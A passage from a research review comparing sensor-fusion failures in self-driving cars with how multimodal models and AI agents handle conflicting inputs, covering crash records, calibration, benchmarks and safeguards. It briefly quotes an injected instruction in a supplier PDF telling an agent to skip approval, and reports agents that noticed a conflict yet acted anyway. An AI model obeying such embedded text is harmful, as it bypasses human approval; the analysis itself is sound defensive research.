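Cruise recalled the software in 300 vehicles and had already updated all of them by 25 March. It called the problem exceptionally rare, noting that its cars had driven more than a million miles without a driver and had no other collision of this kind. But the faulty code dated from 12 January, ten weeks before the crash, so many of those miles may have been driven before it was introduced. Cruise also found the error extremely unlikely in simulations, which are better evidence, but it published no figures from them.

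About six months later, another Cruise car lost track of a pedestrian who was still in front of it and dragged her along the road. The software should have kept tracking her when it could no longer see her, whereas with the bus it relied too much on a prediction about what it could no longer see. Software can avoid both errors if it increases its uncertainty about a hidden object over time and lets new evidence override the old prediction.

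### Searching for fusion errors in a simulator

In 2022, Zhong and colleagues used a simulator to search for collisions caused by the fusion step in Openpilot. Crash files rarely show what each sensor reported, but a simulator records everything, including the true positions of all vehicles.

Openpilot's default rule for combining radar and camera data used the nearest radar detection when the car was moving very slowly and was close to another vehicle. Otherwise, if the camera's confidence in a vehicle ahead was 50% or lower, the output was "none", whatever the radar reported. If the confidence was higher, the software used the matching radar detection, or the camera's own if nothing matched.

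In one simulated crash, a cyclist cut in 2.9 metres ahead of the car. The radar placed the cyclist at 3.9 metres. The camera detected something at 11.8 metres with a confidence of 13.5, presumably a percentage, so the fusion step output "none", meaning that nothing was ahead, and the car accelerated into the cyclist. This is modality dominance, because the camera could override the radar. It is also overconfident fusion, because a low camera score and a nearby radar detection are grounds for doubt, but the output indicated a clear road.

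The researchers' program generated traffic scenarios, favouring those in which the car came close to crashing and the combined output was far from the truth even though at least one sensor was close to it. It then replayed each collision, changing only the fusion rule so that it always chose the most accurate sensor. If the collision no longer happened, the researchers counted it as a fusion error. They found more than 150 such errors across Openpilot's default rule and an alternative based on a Kalman filter.

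The replay is a good test of cause because it changes only one thing. But the replacement rule uses the true position of the vehicle ahead, which no real car has, so some of the 150 errors may be cases in which no realistic rule could have determined which sensor to trust. The number also isn't a failure rate, since the program was searching for crashes. And Openpilot's software from 2022 is weak evidence about current driver assistance systems.

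### Are detectors honest about their errors?

Better fusion rules need reliable estimates of each sensor's uncertainty, but a neural network may not provide them. A detector is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 90% of the detections it makes with 90% confidence are correct. Researchers often measure the mismatch with the expected calibration error. They group detections by confidence, calculate the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. If a detector makes 100 detections at 90% confidence, of which 60 are correct, and 100 at 50% confidence, of which 50 are correct, the gaps are 30 and 0 percentage points, so the error is 15 points.

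*Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov et al., 2026) reports that modern 3D detectors remain poorly calibrated, especially in conditions that differ from their training data. The usual correction divides the detector's raw score by a fixed number, the "temperature". For example, a raw score of 3 gives a confidence of 95%, and a temperature of 2 reduces this to 82%. But a temperature that suits clear weather can be far too low in snow, where detections with the same score may be correct much less often.

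Their method instead adjusts the temperature for each object, depending on how closely the network's internal description of it resembles those of correctly detected objects in the training data. It also corrects the detector's estimates of its errors in position and size. It beat the standard corrections for both a camera detector and a lidar detector, in familiar and changed conditions. But the researchers tested the two detectors separately, so the results don't show whether combining them increases or reduces overconfidence.

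Other recent methods vary the weight given to each sensor. *MambaFusion* (2026) criticizes earlier designs, including BEVFusion, for typically using fixed or globally shared weights that ignore how a sensor's reliability varies across a scene. Its own design gives less weight to regions with high estimated variance. *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2025) multiplies each sensor's features by a confidence score before adding them. Both approaches depend on the quality of these estimates. A network whose estimates don't reflect the effect of fog will still give a high weight to a camera in fog.

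A simpler method lowers a lidar detector's confidence when the camera doesn't support it. In *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026), detections that the camera confirms keep their full score, those it contradicts keep 85%, and those with no camera evidence keep 60%. This raised mean average precision from 59.6 to 63.0. But mean average precision depends on how detections are ranked, so halving every score would leave it unchanged. The gain shows that the camera helped separate good detections from bad ones, but it doesn't show that the final scores matched how often detections were correct. The rule could also be dangerous at night, when it would lower the score of a pedestrian whom the lidar detects but the camera can't see.

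There is little direct evidence on the calibration of fused detectors. A convincing test would compare the calibration of camera, lidar and fused detectors on the same scenes, with separate results for cases where the sensors disagree.

### What models report when inputs conflict

A multimodal model has two kinds of confidence: the probability it assigns to the words of its answer, and the number it gives when asked how sure it is. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) finds that the two often diverge. For some correct answers, the model's stated confidence was below 60%, or even 25%, although its internal probabilities favoured them.

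On MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about images, all the models were overconfident under every prompting strategy the researchers used, with calibration error above 20 points. Models that solved more problems weren't necessarily better calibrated.

These difficult questions didn't test conflicting inputs, which should change a model's confidence by a specific amount. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the image supports one at 9 to 1 while the caption supports the other at 9 to 1. If the inputs are equally reliable and independent, the evidence cancels out, and the model should be 50% sure of each answer. A model that is still 90% sure of one has in effect ignored an input.

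There is some evidence on whether models detect the conflict in the first place. *SIGNPOST-Bench* (2026) gave two models photos with inserted text that didn't fit the scene. When asked whether text and scene were consistent, Gemini-2.5-Flash identified 35.2% of the conflicts and GPT-4o-mini 13.9%. When asked which country a photo showed, Gemini-2.5-Flash followed the misleading text in 37.7% of cases and GPT-4o-mini in 56.8%.

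A model that doesn't report a conflict even when asked about it directly is unlikely to warn its user when the question is about something else. But both models are now well behind the best ones, and a model can detect a conflict without lowering its confidence. Models can also register a mismatch internally and still answer from the wrong input, as in the experiments by Hua and colleagues. There seem to be no good published measurements of how far current models lower their stated confidence when two inputs conflict.

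### One source in two formats

An agent often receives the same information more than once. A screenshot and the page's code come from the same website, so if the site shows an outdated account balance, both will contain it. The agent may also save a note about the balance and later read the note alongside the page, much like the two cars that pass an estimate back and forth. Agreement between the screenshot, the code and the note is good evidence that the agent read the page correctly, but not that the balance is up to date.

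We don't yet know whether models treat such copies as independent sources, but a formula that Barua and colleagues fitted to four small models gives some reason for concern. The formula assigns one weight to text and another to images. Both weights should be 1 when the inputs are independent, but they should add up to 1 when the inputs are two copies of the same evidence. A model that used the same weights in both cases would be wrong in at least one. However, the researchers fitted the formula to conflicting inputs, so it may not describe how models combine inputs that agree.

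The experiments by Lee and colleagues came close to testing this, but no model received the same passage in both formats at once. The researchers also recorded each model's answers but not its confidence. They counted a model as following a passage only if it gave that passage's answer all three times. This consistency can't be used as a measure of confidence, because a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

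A direct test would need only a small change. Researchers could show a model one passage as text, the same passage as both text and picture, and two passages from independent sources, and compare its confidence each time. If one passage justifies odds of 9 to 1, the results should look like this:

| What the model receives | Justified confidence | Confidence if each format counts as a source |
|---|---|---|
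| One passage as text | 90% | 90% |
| The same passage as text and picture | 90% | 98.8% |
| Two independent passages | 98.8% | 98.8% |

A small rise in the second case could be legitimate if one format is hard to read and the other is clearer. Adding a condition with the same text printed twice would show whether repetition alone has an effect. Comparing the model's confidence with its accuracy should also reveal double counting. A model that is 98.8% sure of each of 200 answers should get two or three wrong, but if it has counted every passage twice, it will get about 20 wrong.

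## How far the comparison between vehicles and AI agents holds

Investigators have documented some vehicle crashes almost moment by moment, whereas AI agents have left no comparable public record. It is therefore tempting to use the crashes to predict how agents will fail. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. Vehicles and AI agents both work out one state of the world from several imperfect inputs.
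2. Some vehicle failures arose when software combined the inputs, and not only in the sensors.
3. AI agents combine their inputs in a similar way.

If all three premises are true, agents will probably fail in ways similar to vehicles. The strength of this prediction depends on how similar the two are, and some of the premises hold better than others.

### What Cummings and Koopman learn from cars

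In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who has served as NHTSA's senior safety adviser, argues that the AI in cars and large language models rest on the same principles. Both rely on statistical patterns in their training data, whether they are predicting the next steering input or the next word. In her view, neither can assess whether its estimate is good enough to act on, and both perform poorly when conditions no longer match that data.

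In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, Cummings extends the comparison to agents. She classes a self-driving car as "agentic AI" because its perception and decision software controls a physical system in a continuous loop. There are no public data on generative AI in weapons, so she uses the record of self-driving cars to predict what would go wrong. She reports that missed objects account for about 10% of crashes in the federal data and that false detections have caused twice as many. She calls the false detections hallucinations, the usual word for things a language model makes up.

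A phantom obstacle and an invented court case can both be called hallucinations because the evidence doesn't support either, but they don't necessarily have the same cause. A car may brake because a shadow looks like an object, while a language model can invent a case without any misleading input.

One of Cummings's main examples, a Cruise car's collision with an articulated bus in 2023, is also uncertain. She writes that the car's model estimated where the rear of the bus was from the dimensions of a normal bus and rejected correct lidar data, which would be a clear case of discarded evidence. But in its recall filing, Cruise attributed the crash to an outdated prediction and mentioned no disagreement between sensors.

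Koopman, who analysed Cruise's pedestrian crash, uses driverless taxis as the main example in his book *Embodied AI Safety*. James (2026), in *EXPO NEWS*, quotes him as looking beyond cars to humanoid robots and anything else with AI that can affect the outside world. In *514*, an interview on the Embedded podcast, Koopman tells engineers to generalize from the car examples to their own systems.

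Two of his lessons apply whatever software is involved. The first concerns common-cause errors, which he illustrates with the DC-10 airliner. Its three hydraulic lines for the flight controls all ran together, and when a cargo hatch opened in flight, the cabin floor collapsed and cut all three. An agent that checks a web page against its own notes from that page has the same weakness. The second lesson is that a long run of correct behavior leaves a supervisor unprepared for a failure. Someone whose car has stopped correctly at a thousand red lights isn't ready to step in when it drives through one, and a person who has approved a thousand correct agent actions probably isn't ready to catch a wrong one.

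But Koopman also limits the comparison, saying that an image classifier sometimes makes mistakes, whereas a chatbot generates plausible language without regard for whether it is true. His claim fits models that describe images they were never given. It is too broad for models that are given evidence, since Hua and colleagues could recover the correct image label from the activations of models that gave the wrong answer.

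### Doubts about transfer

*Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey that covers humanoids, drones and cars, challenges the comparison most directly. It finds that weaknesses discovered in one kind of machine often don't transfer to another, because the machines differ in how they move, what they sense and how much harm they can do. If lessons from cars don't reliably apply to drones, which also carry cameras through physical space, they are even less certain to apply to an agent that reads invoices. The survey adds that the field has no widely adopted classification of failures across machines. Without one, it is hard to show whether two machines share a failure.

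Other critics stress what is special about AI with a body. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Risks from Embodied AI Require Urgent Policy Action*, contrast embodied AI with "virtual AI" and argue that existing policies for autonomous vehicles don't cover all the risks of embodied AI. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson expect the combination of frontier models and general-purpose robots to create risks far beyond immediate physical harm. These are good reasons not to copy car regulation for every kind of AI, but they have less bearing on whether a car and an agent can mishandle conflicting inputs in the same way.

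### One scene or several sources

The first premise fits vehicles well. A camera, a lidar and a radar observe the same street within a fraction of a second, and engineers can measure each sensor's error against a known position.

An agent's inputs may describe different times or different things. Suppose an email from Monday gives a warehouse's stock as 40 units and a database query on Thursday gives 25. Both can be right, because the warehouse may have sold 15 units in between. Averaging the two figures would give 32.5, which was not the stock on any day. The agent has to work out what each source describes before it combines them.

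Vehicles and agents also face different kinds of errors. If two sensors measure the distance to a car as 60 and 61 metres, a value in between is usually better than either. If one copy of an invoice lists $1,200 and another lists $2,100 because someone swapped two digits, the average, $1,650, is certainly wrong. A developer could measure how often a familiar supplier's invoices contain errors, but an agent often has to use a document with no track record.

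A vehicle's map is its closest equivalent to the documents an agent reads, because both can be out of date. Conflicts between maps and cameras may therefore be more useful for understanding agents than conflicts between radar and cameras.

Text can carry instructions as well as evidence. A lidar echo can't change a car's destination, but a supplier's PDF can contain the sentence "Pay this invoice immediately and skip the approval step." Estimating the document's accuracy doesn't settle what the agent should do, because an accurate document can still have no authority over the agent. Cars have a limited version of this problem with road signs and police hand signals, but those come from a small, fixed set, while written instructions can cover any action the agent is able to take.

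### Similar failures, different machinery

The second premise is true, but the evidence is narrow. Combination errors clearly occurred in Tempe and in the San Francisco dragging, and apparently in the bus crash. The files on Williston and San Antonio don't establish that any sensor had the right information. The record shows that such failures happen, but it doesn't show that they are common.

Whether the third premise holds depends on which vehicles and agents one compares. Uber's software dropped the pedestrian's past positions because of an explicit rule. A multimodal model's attention has no such rule, and an engineer can't correct its errors by editing one line. Cummings's claim about shared principles fits the neural networks that detect objects better than the hand-written logic that tracked them.

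But the software around an agent can contain explicit rules. If a program deletes the oldest tool outputs when the model's input gets too long, it may delete the only correct one, much as Uber's reset did. And some newer vehicles use one large network for most of the driving task, which makes them much more like multimodal agents.

### Time to look again

A car at 40 mph travels 18 metres in a second, so it often has to act on the evidence it already has. An agent can usually gather more by reloading the page, querying another database or asking the user. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs onboard software at Waymo, makes this contrast in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), saying that even the best models still hallucinate and that physical AI has no refresh button. He also warns about competitors' reliance on single end-to-end systems, a criticism that serves Waymo's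 commercial interests.

AI agents and vehicles differ less than they seem to in whether they can undo actions or ask for help. Some actions on a computer, such as sending an email or a payment, are hard or impossible to undo, and cars can also ask for help once they have stopped. Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026) describes a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025, when Waymo's cars stopped to wait for remote operators and gridlocked the city. If thousands of agents asked human reviewers for help during the same database failure, they could cause a similar queue.

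More importantly, an agent looks again only if something prompts it to. In the web tasks with a false page structure, agents rarely recovered from the error, even though every later step gave them accurate information.

Cars have a clear advantage over AI agents because physical events expose many of the cars' errors. A Cruise car that had misjudged a pedestrian's position eventually stopped because one wheel was turning at the wrong speed. An agent's wrong sales total can stay in a spreadsheet unnoticed for months. Agents may therefore make more errors in combining inputs than their developers know about, and the developers get less of the feedback they need to correct them.

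### How multimodal models drive

Driving systems built on multimodal models are the best available test of the comparison. They drive cars using the kind of model that AI agents use, so the scene and the time pressure stay the same while the method of combining inputs changes. If they show the same sensor fusion failures as earlier systems, changing the method isn't enough to prevent those failures. The test can't show how agents handle documents from different dates.

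Engineers call these systems vision-language-action models. Like other multimodal models, they pass camera images and text to a language model. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists other possible inputs, including instructions, traffic rules and the car's status, such as its speed. The output can be a description, a broad decision such as "slow down", a control signal or a trajectory (the path the car should follow over the next few seconds). Some models write the action as text. Others pass the language model's internal results to a separate network that calculates the trajectory directly or generates it step by step from random numbers.

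### DriveBench

*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduces DriveBench, a benchmark for checking whether models that answer questions about a road scene use the picture. The paper tests 12 models on 20,498 questions with clean images, with 15 kinds of damaged image, and with black images that leave only the text. The table shows how often seven of the models chose the right answer to perception questions, such as whether a car is turning. With three options, guessing would be right about 33% of the time.

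| Model | Clean image | Black image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2-VL (7B) | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL (72B) | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |

GPT-4o and the larger Qwen2-VL do equally well with images, but only Qwen2-VL needs them. An ordinary accuracy score can't tell the two apart.

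The models that did well without images had clues in the text. Many questions name the camera and give the object's coordinates, and a model can use these to guess which way a car is probably moving. The images added nothing to GPT-4o's accuracy, though they may have changed individual answers. The images did contain useful information, since people who saw them answered 93.3% of perception questions correctly.

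On open-ended questions, GPT-4o kept about 95% of its score when given a black image. This result is weaker evidence because another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, graded the answers and may have given high scores to plausible advice such as keeping a safe distance.

Damaged images lowered people's scores on questions about the car's own behaviour from 69.5 to 54.1, while GPT-4o's fell only from 45.4 to 44.3. The smaller drop is not necessarily evidence of robustness, because a model that makes little use of the images would also score about the same when they are damaged.

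The models rarely mentioned the damage on their own. When Xie and colleagues named it in the question, for example by referring to a snowy day, GPT-4o's accuracy fell for 14 of the 15 kinds of damage, and some models replied that they couldn't determine the answer. Naming the damage may just have made them more cautious. But several models could identify the type of damage when asked directly, so they had at least some of the information.

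All these models are now old, and answering questions isn't driving. Newer tests look at the planned path instead.

### Driving without the picture

He, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, tested Impromptu-VLA, which receives one front camera image and a text record of the car's last three seconds. They first compared its planned paths with those of human drivers in recorded traffic. Removing the image raised the average error by 7.1%, from 0.311 to 0.333 metres. In most recorded moments a car continues as before, so its recent motion is enough to predict where it goes next.

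They then put the model in a simulator, where its actions affected what happened next. Without the image, its safety score fell by 14.6%. In one example, the model slowed for a stationary car when it had the image and drove on when it didn't, so it was using the camera to some extent. But it collided in 76.6% of scenarios even with a clean image, which left limited room for it to get worse.

Lowering the image's resolution, by shrinking it by 90% and enlarging it again, cut the safety score by 31.5%, more than twice the loss from removing the image. The model apparently kept relying on the degraded image when it should have discounted it. The scores are noisy, however. Shuffling large blocks of the image raised the score by 8%, although scrambling an image should not improve driving.

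A controller can also score well at driving without perceiving the scene. In *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026), a controller that always answered "SLOW" outperformed one that calculated its actions from the scene's geometry. The study therefore tested models with blank and mirrored images. If a model uses the image, mirroring it should change the model's answer from "left" to "right". None of the six models run locally passed the tests for both speed and steering, and some that recognized hazards ahead failed to swap left and right consistently.

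### The obstacle that didn't change the plan

*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest parallel to Tempe. It studies Alpamayo-1.5, an NVIDIA model that takes images from four cameras and a record of the car's recent motion, writes out its reasoning, and then generates a path for the next 6.4 seconds. The study uses pairs of simulated scenes that differ only in whether there is a stationary obstacle in the lane, 8 to 30 metres ahead.

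A simple classifier could tell from the model's internal image data whether the obstacle was there, with a score of 0.998 out of 1, yet 58.1% of the planned paths ran into the obstacle. In 24 scenes from a separate simulation, a car ahead stopped and the model had to brake to avoid it. The model slowed by about 2 metres per second and still hit the car in 13 of them.

The model's plans followed the car's recent speed more than the camera images. Removing the motion record changed the planned distance roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras. Some reliance on speed is legitimate, because no driver can plan how far to travel without knowing the current speed. The gap between the model's written reasoning and its plans is stronger evidence of a problem. When the researchers turned a stopped vehicle sideways across the lane, the share of written reasoning that called for a stop rose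 from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres.

The model might have been unable to plan a stop at all. To test this, the researchers left its weights alone and changed how it generates a path. The model starts from random numbers and adjusts them in small steps, and the researchers added a correction to each step:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + Δt·v(xₖ) − ηₖ·∇E(xₖ).

Here xₖ is the unfinished path, Δt is the step size and v is the trained network's proposed adjustment. E is a penalty that grows when the path passes a safe stopping point, ∇E is the direction in which E grows fastest, and ηₖ sets the strength of the correction. When the correction used the obstacle's exact position, the share of paths that hit the obstacle fell from 58.1% to 14.5%. All the remaining hits were at 8 metres, where the car often had no room to stop. In the 24 braking scenes, collisions fell from 13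 to none. The model could plan a stop, but the obstacle had too little influence on the plan.

All the hazards were artificial, and a classifier's success shows that information is present but doesn't show that the model uses it. In the second simulator, retrained classifiers distinguished vehicles from empty road better than they distinguished stopped vehicles from moving ones. The model may therefore represent the presence of a car ahead more clearly than the danger of hitting it. But the model's written reasoning makes it hard to argue that the model never recognized the need to stop.

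The problem also appears in other models. Senna selected slowing or stopping in 12% of cases both with and without a hazard, even though it often described the stopped vehicle. VaVAM, which receives no speed record, collided as often as Alpamayo in the same scenes and left the road in most runs. Removing the dominant input therefore doesn't by itself make a model respond properly to the other inputs.

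### Which patterns carry over

Two failures share a mechanism if the same step goes wrong for the same reason. A remedy for one is then a good candidate for the other. If only the results look alike, the remedy may not transfer.

Modality dominance arises the same way in multimodal models and in vehicles that learn how to combine their inputs. In both, training rewards reliance on whichever input predicts the data most easily, which explains why Alpamayo follows its past speed and why some robot arms ignore a new instruction. Hand-written priority rules, such as Ford's preference for road signs over the map, also make one input dominate, but the cause is the rule itself, which engineers can change directly.

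Uber's software and Alpamayo both made too little use of evidence they had, but for different reasons. Uber's software stopped using the pedestrian's earlier positions, while Alpamayo still had the obstacle in its internal data but gave it too little influence. Keeping more history would have helped Uber's car but wouldn't help a model that already has the information.

Vehicles and AI agents can also both degrade silently, but present evidence suggests that the causes differ. NHTSA suspects that Tesla's software often failed to detect that its cameras were impaired. In contrast, models in DriveBench could often identify the damage when asked, and OpenAI's agents received explicit errors about missing files. Those failures came at least partly from not using or reporting available information. This conclusion could change if Tesla's records showed that its software had detected the glare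 and continued anyway.

No published test of an AI agent seems to have shown overconfident fusion, in which adding a second input raises a model's confidence more than its accuracy. USC Viterbi's *When Self-Driving Trucks Don’t Know What They Don’t Know* (2025) calls overconfidence a big problem for AI in safety-critical systems, and experiments have found it in models that answer questions about images. But a model can be overconfident with a single input, so this evidence doesn't show that fusion is the cause.

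## Safeguards in how inputs are combined

A correct sensor reading only helps if it isn't lost when the software combines it with other readings. One way to protect it is to process each sensor's data separately for as long as possible, so that a bad camera image can't affect how the software interprets the radar.

### Separate perception channels

Mobileye, which develops driver assistance and automated driving systems, builds two complete pictures of the road in separate channels, one using only cameras and the other only radar and lidar. Its *True Redundancy* contrasts this with designs in which each sensor contributes part of a single picture. The company runs a separate fleet of test cars for each channel, according to its *AV safety demands true redundancy*. In the finished system, the camera channel is the "backbone" and the radar-lidar channel is a backup.

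This design addresses modality dominance and silent degradation. A camera channel that never receives lidar data can't come to depend on it the way the detector BEVFusion did.

Separate channels give less protection against discarded evidence. A rule in Uber's tracking software discarded the pedestrian's past positions, and two channels with the same rule would both have discarded them. So it helps if the channels also use different software. Within its camera channel, Mobileye detects vehicles both by recognizing patterns in one image and by triangulating between several cameras.

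Mobileye's main argument is about testing. If each channel misses a critical object once in 10,000 hours and the misses are independent, both miss the same object about once in 100 million hours. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give the amount of testing needed to show that a failure rate is below p, if no failures occur:

N = −ln(α)/p,

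where α is the accepted chance of being wrong. With α at 5%, showing directly that the whole system meets the 100-million-hour target takes about 300 million hours. Showing that each channel meets its own target takes only about 37,000 hours per channel, even with α halved to allow for two tests.

### Do the channels fail together?

The saving depends on independence. If each channel fails with probability p and the failures have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both fail is

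p² + ρp(1 − p).

If each channel fails once in 10,000 hours, a correlation of 0.001 between their failures makes joint failures eleven times as frequent as they would be if the channels failed independently, or about one in 9 million hours. To rule out a correlation that small by driving alone, Mobileye would need about 27 million hours without a joint failure. Testing the channels separately can't reveal the correlation.

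Gottschalk and colleagues found much larger correlations in small image-recognition tasks. Even when networks had different training data and designs, their errors had a correlation close to 0.60. Giving the networks different views of the same three-dimensional digits reduced the correlation, but not enough to get the full benefit of independence. Special training could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks worse.

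These figures probably overstate the problem for Mobileye, because a camera and a radar differ far more than two views of a digit. But some causes of error affect both channels. Possenti and colleagues describe software faults that freeze or delay data before fusion, which could affect data from every sensor that shares the faulty component. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) recommends either verifying that channels are independent or using a statistical model that allows for related errors. In its argument, Mobileye multiplies the two miss rates but gives no measured rate of joint misses.

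The multiplication is also valid only if the car brakes when either channel reports an obstacle, and that rule adds the channels' false alarms together. If the camera "backbone" could overrule the backup, the car would miss as many obstacles as the camera channel does alone.

The hardware is also too expensive for consumer cars under existing approaches, according to Mobileye's *Radar LiDAR fact sheet*. The fact sheet proposes radar all around the car and a single forward-facing lidar, because a radar costs a tenth as much as a lidar.

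### Training with inputs removed

Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, argues that a car with separate channels can continue safely if one fails, whereas a car that merges raw data early has to stop at once. Training can reduce that difference through modality dropout, in which developers blank out one input in some training examples so that the network has to learn to manage with the others. This technique addresses both modality dominance and the loss of accuracy when an input disappears.

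*Do More Modalities Always Help?* (2026) compared several kinds of multimodal model and found that a model given ordinary training on all inputs generally does worse when an input is missing than one trained without it. In vehicles, the detector UniBEV coped better with missing sensors than BEVFusion, but the two also differ in design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

In *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026) tested a version of the method on a two-armed robot. During training, they used the attention weights to estimate which input the model relied on most, and blanked out that input in up to 60% of examples. They also rewarded the model for spreading its attention evenly over images, instructions and motor currents. The robot then tried six tasks, such as closing a zipper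 and folding a towel, five times each. In further trials, they cut all camera input for a random 10% of the short action sequences the model plans.

| Training | Successes with all inputs | Successes with intermittent camera loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| Dropping the dominant input | 15 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Dropping a random input | 4 of 30 | Not tested |

The gap of 13 successes under camera loss is too large to be plausibly due to chance, but its cause is less certain. The reward for even attention had already balanced the three inputs before the dropping began, and the random version lacked that reward, so the choice of which input to drop may not explain the difference. The test also blanked out images the same way training did. Glare, which degrades the image instead of removing it, could be harder to handle.

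Spreading attention evenly across inputs can be the wrong weighting for a task. The robot trained with targeted dropout never closed the zipper, while the one with ordinary training closed it in three of five attempts. The task may require more reliance on the camera because the zipper tab is small.

*AffectVerse* (2026), a paper on recognizing emotions from several inputs, reports the effects of dropping inputs during training. Without this dropout, a missing input lowered the score by 5.12 points. Dropping inputs in 15% of training cases reduced that loss by 63%, but lowered the score with all inputs by 0.57 points. On these figures, dropout improves the average score only if an input is missing more than about 18% of the time. A dropout rate of 30% lowered the score with all inputs by 1.95 points and was never the best choice. The average score is the wrong measure for a robot or a car,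 though, if mistakes made without the camera do more damage than other mistakes.

Dropout can also make silent degradation harder to notice. A robot that works almost as well without its camera gives its operator little sign that the camera has failed, so the system still needs to detect and report the failure.

### Checking for a conflict before answering

Another safeguard is to compare the inputs and resolve any conflict before producing an answer. The gate in a vehicle's tracker does something similar. The Cruise car's software had a front obstacle and a side track for the same pedestrian, and a check comparing the two might have kept the car from moving off.

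Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict*, studied conflicts between a question and an image. They distinguish three types:

- **Object conflict:** the question mentions something that isn't in the image, such as the colour of a ball when there is no ball.
- **Attribute conflict:** the object is there but has a different property, such as a green apple that the question calls red.
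- **Relationship conflict:** the objects are there but are arranged differently, such as a cat on the floor that the question places on the table.

The researchers took images and questions from an existing collection, had a language model rewrite the questions to create conflicts, and had people check the results. This produced 20,000 examples, 2,000 of them for testing. They then compared three remedies: a prompt telling the model to check whether the image contains what the question mentions, fine-tuning on correct answers, and reinforcement learning that rewarded the model when its answer matched the correct one in meaning.

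The table shows how often each model accepted the false premise, as judged by a GPT-4o model.

| Model | No remedy | Prompt | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57% | 57% | – | – |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 71% | 70% | 70% | 57% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 84% | 85% | 52% | 30% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 67% | 50% | 43% | 31% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 41% | 60% | 33% | 17% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 48% | 37% | 32% | 20% |

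Reinforcement learning worked best but was unstable. InstructBLIP began producing long, repetitive text during training, and its results varied widely between runs. Relationship conflicts remained the hardest. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2-VL-7B still accepted 40% of them, compared with 26% of attribute conflicts and 14% of object conflicts.

Every test question contained a conflict, so a model that always denied the premise would get a perfect score. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran the trained models on nine general benchmarks. Qwen2-VL-7B's scores barely fell on most of them, which suggests that it had learned more than to always deny the premise. InstructBLIP lost half its score on one benchmark after fine-tuning and three quarters on two others after reinforcement learning.

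Developers can also detect conflicts without retraining. Pan and colleagues run a model once with only the image and once with only the text, then measure how similar the two sets of likely answers are. They intervene more strongly when the similarity is low, using a threshold set from 200 examples. This method is the closest equivalent to Mobileye's separate channels, but it requires extra runs for each question, and the same model produces both answers. In *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026), simple classifiers detected conflicts from the internal activations of three models, scoring 93% to 99% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. Steering the models with these signals reduced conflicts in their reasoning by 60% to 80%.

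Detecting a conflict between inputs doesn't show which one is right. *Seeing What Should Be Heard* (2026) trained a model on questions about sounds paired with misleading images. Training on every combination of sound and image raised the share of answers that followed the sound from 43% to 61%. Training only to label mismatches lowered it to 34%, partly because the model often gave no usable answer.

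### Agents that should stop

In *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?*, Huang, Ju and colleagues (2026) tested this safeguard on agents that operate phone screens. The agents received instructions that either contradicted themselves or didn't fit the screen, such as to click the red button when every button was blue. The right response was to stop and report the conflict. When agents failed, they either never checked the instruction or mentioned the conflict in their reasoning but clicked anyway.

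The researchers tried prompting the agent to check first. For models whose internal activations they could access, they also added a steering method. It compares the model's internal state with the states that conflicts usually produce, and pushes the model towards stopping if the two are similar enough. The table covers instructions that didn't match what was on the screen.

| Agent | Stopped correctly, no safeguard | With the prompt | With prompt and steering | Success on normal tasks, before and after |
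|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1% | 48% | – | 76% → 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 42% | – | 70% → 67% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7% | 37% | 71% | 77% → 76% |
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 2% | 4% | 67% | 75% → 71% |

OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which may stop more often. The prompt costs almost nothing, so developers have little reason to omit it, but even with it GPT-5 acted wrongly or failed to report the conflict about half the time. Steering must also be selective, because when the researchers applied it to every instruction, Qwen3-VL-8B's success on normal tasks fell from 71% to 46%.

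A safeguard is much less useful if it works only on the kind of conflict it was tuned on. When Huang and colleagues tuned the steering on one source of screens and tested it on another, Qwen3-VL-8B still handled 65% to 66% of conflicts, compared with 70% after tuning on the full mix. On a separate benchmark of requests for things that weren't on the screen, Qwen3-VL-32B's score rose from 13% to 86%.

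Longer tasks were harder. The researchers wrote 50 in which the conflict appeared only after several steps, for example when the agent reached a page and the requested item wasn't there. Qwen3-VL-8B handled 2% of these without a safeguard, 12% with the prompt and still only 36% with steering as well. This test is small, but it is the closest to real work. Lee and colleagues also measured their modest gains from fine-tuning on a dataset they hadn't used for training.

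### Keeping more than one explanation

When evidence conflicts, a system can postpone the decision and keep several explanations, each with a probability and a history. This mainly guards against discarding evidence and fusing inputs with too much confidence.

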